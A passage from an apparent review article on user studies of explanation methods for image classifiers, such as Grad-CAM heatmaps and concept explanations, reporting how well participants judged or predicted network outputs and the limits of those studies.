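- ProtoTree, which arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

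| Images and method | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct class chosen from four, network right | Correct class chosen from four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, BagNet | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
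| ImageNet, BagNet | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants accepted, on average, about 60% of the wrong predictions and between 66% and 76% of the correct ones, so the explanations did little to help them tell the two apart. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one has just been told.

The reported overall accuracy on the four-way choice is 40%, but the results vary widely. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the right bird in 71.2% of cases when the network was right. When the network was wrong, their accuracy was about the 25% expected from guessing.

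The researchers also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. For birds the network misclassified, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but the correct species only 26.4%. A faithful heatmap should produce roughly this result, because it shows the network's evidence, and people who can't tell the species apart can't judge whether that evidence is good. A named concept might help, because they could look up "yellow wing bar" in a field guide, but someone would have to test that.

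Participants still wanted explanations. They would switch to a network without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Predicting the network's answers

Another way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict the network's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for such a test. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. Other groups received either no explanation or a control map computed without the network.

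Each of the three scenarios had two classes. The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't separate by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples showed its mistakes. The scores below are participants' accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph.

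| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had seen its heatmaps predicted the network's answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. For leaves, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had a statistically significant advantage, but Grad-CAM's advantage was not significant. None of the six methods tested helped with foxes.

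Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap helps when the location of the evidence is enough to guess the network's rule. Someone who sees the snow highlighted, for example, can guess that the network relies on snow. If the network uses the ears to recognize both kinds of fox, people also need to know which property of the ears matters. The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation. But this pattern rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

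Scores on the pixel deletion test did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. ConEx's lead over Grad-CAM on that test is therefore not evidence that people would learn more from ConEx.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT in the same three scenarios and report a significant improvement in two of them. This is the most direct evidence that concept explanations help people predict what a network will do. The two teams share several members, so an independent replication would be useful. CRAFT also illustrates its concepts with example crops, which may have helped as much as the heatmaps did.

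*VisionLogic* (2025) adapted the design to compare its own concepts with those of CRAFT and ACE. It displayed all the concepts in the same format so that no method could gain from a clearer layout. After screening, 161 people took part in the wolf scenario and 190 in the red fox scenario, in groups of 25 to 45. No group saw Grad-CAM, so the comparison can't show whether concepts help more than an ordinary heatmap.

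The number of concepts may matter too. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) had participants recognize concepts in photographs and use them to predict a network's output. It compared explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and explanations that showed ten example images instead. The concept explanations were weighted sums, as in IBD. Adding concepts to such a sum can reduce the residual but gives people more to check.

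*ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a language model, which uses a classifier's answers and explanations to predict the classifier's outputs for new examples. Researchers can then test many methods cheaply. But unlike a language model, people get tired and can overlook concepts in a long list, so its score may not match theirs.

### Small groups and artificial tasks

Most of these studies had between 25 and 60 people for each method, enough to detect only fairly large differences. Participants also varied a great deal. In the HIVE studies, participants shown Grad-CAM explanations for birds averaged 71.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 33.3 points. With 50 participants, that gives a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points.

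Nearly all the participants were online workers without specialist knowledge. Those in the HIVE studies rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. An engineer might make better use of a residual or a negative contribution, and a botanist might recognize a leaf feature that a layperson would not.

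The tasks were also simpler than the problems explanations are supposed to solve. In CRP's black-border study, participants knew which artifact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues note that the border was hard to see in SHAP's maps because it belonged to many separate regions, so SHAP's low score partly reflects the choice of artifact. Even so, the study is one of the few in which people used concept heatmaps to find a fault in a network.

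Kim, Meister and colleagues describe their own tests as far from real-world use, and would ideally have bird experts choose between methods for their own work. A comparable study in pathology could give pathologists a network with flaws they didn't know about, and count how many of the flaws they found with Grad-CAM, with concept heatmaps and with no explanation.
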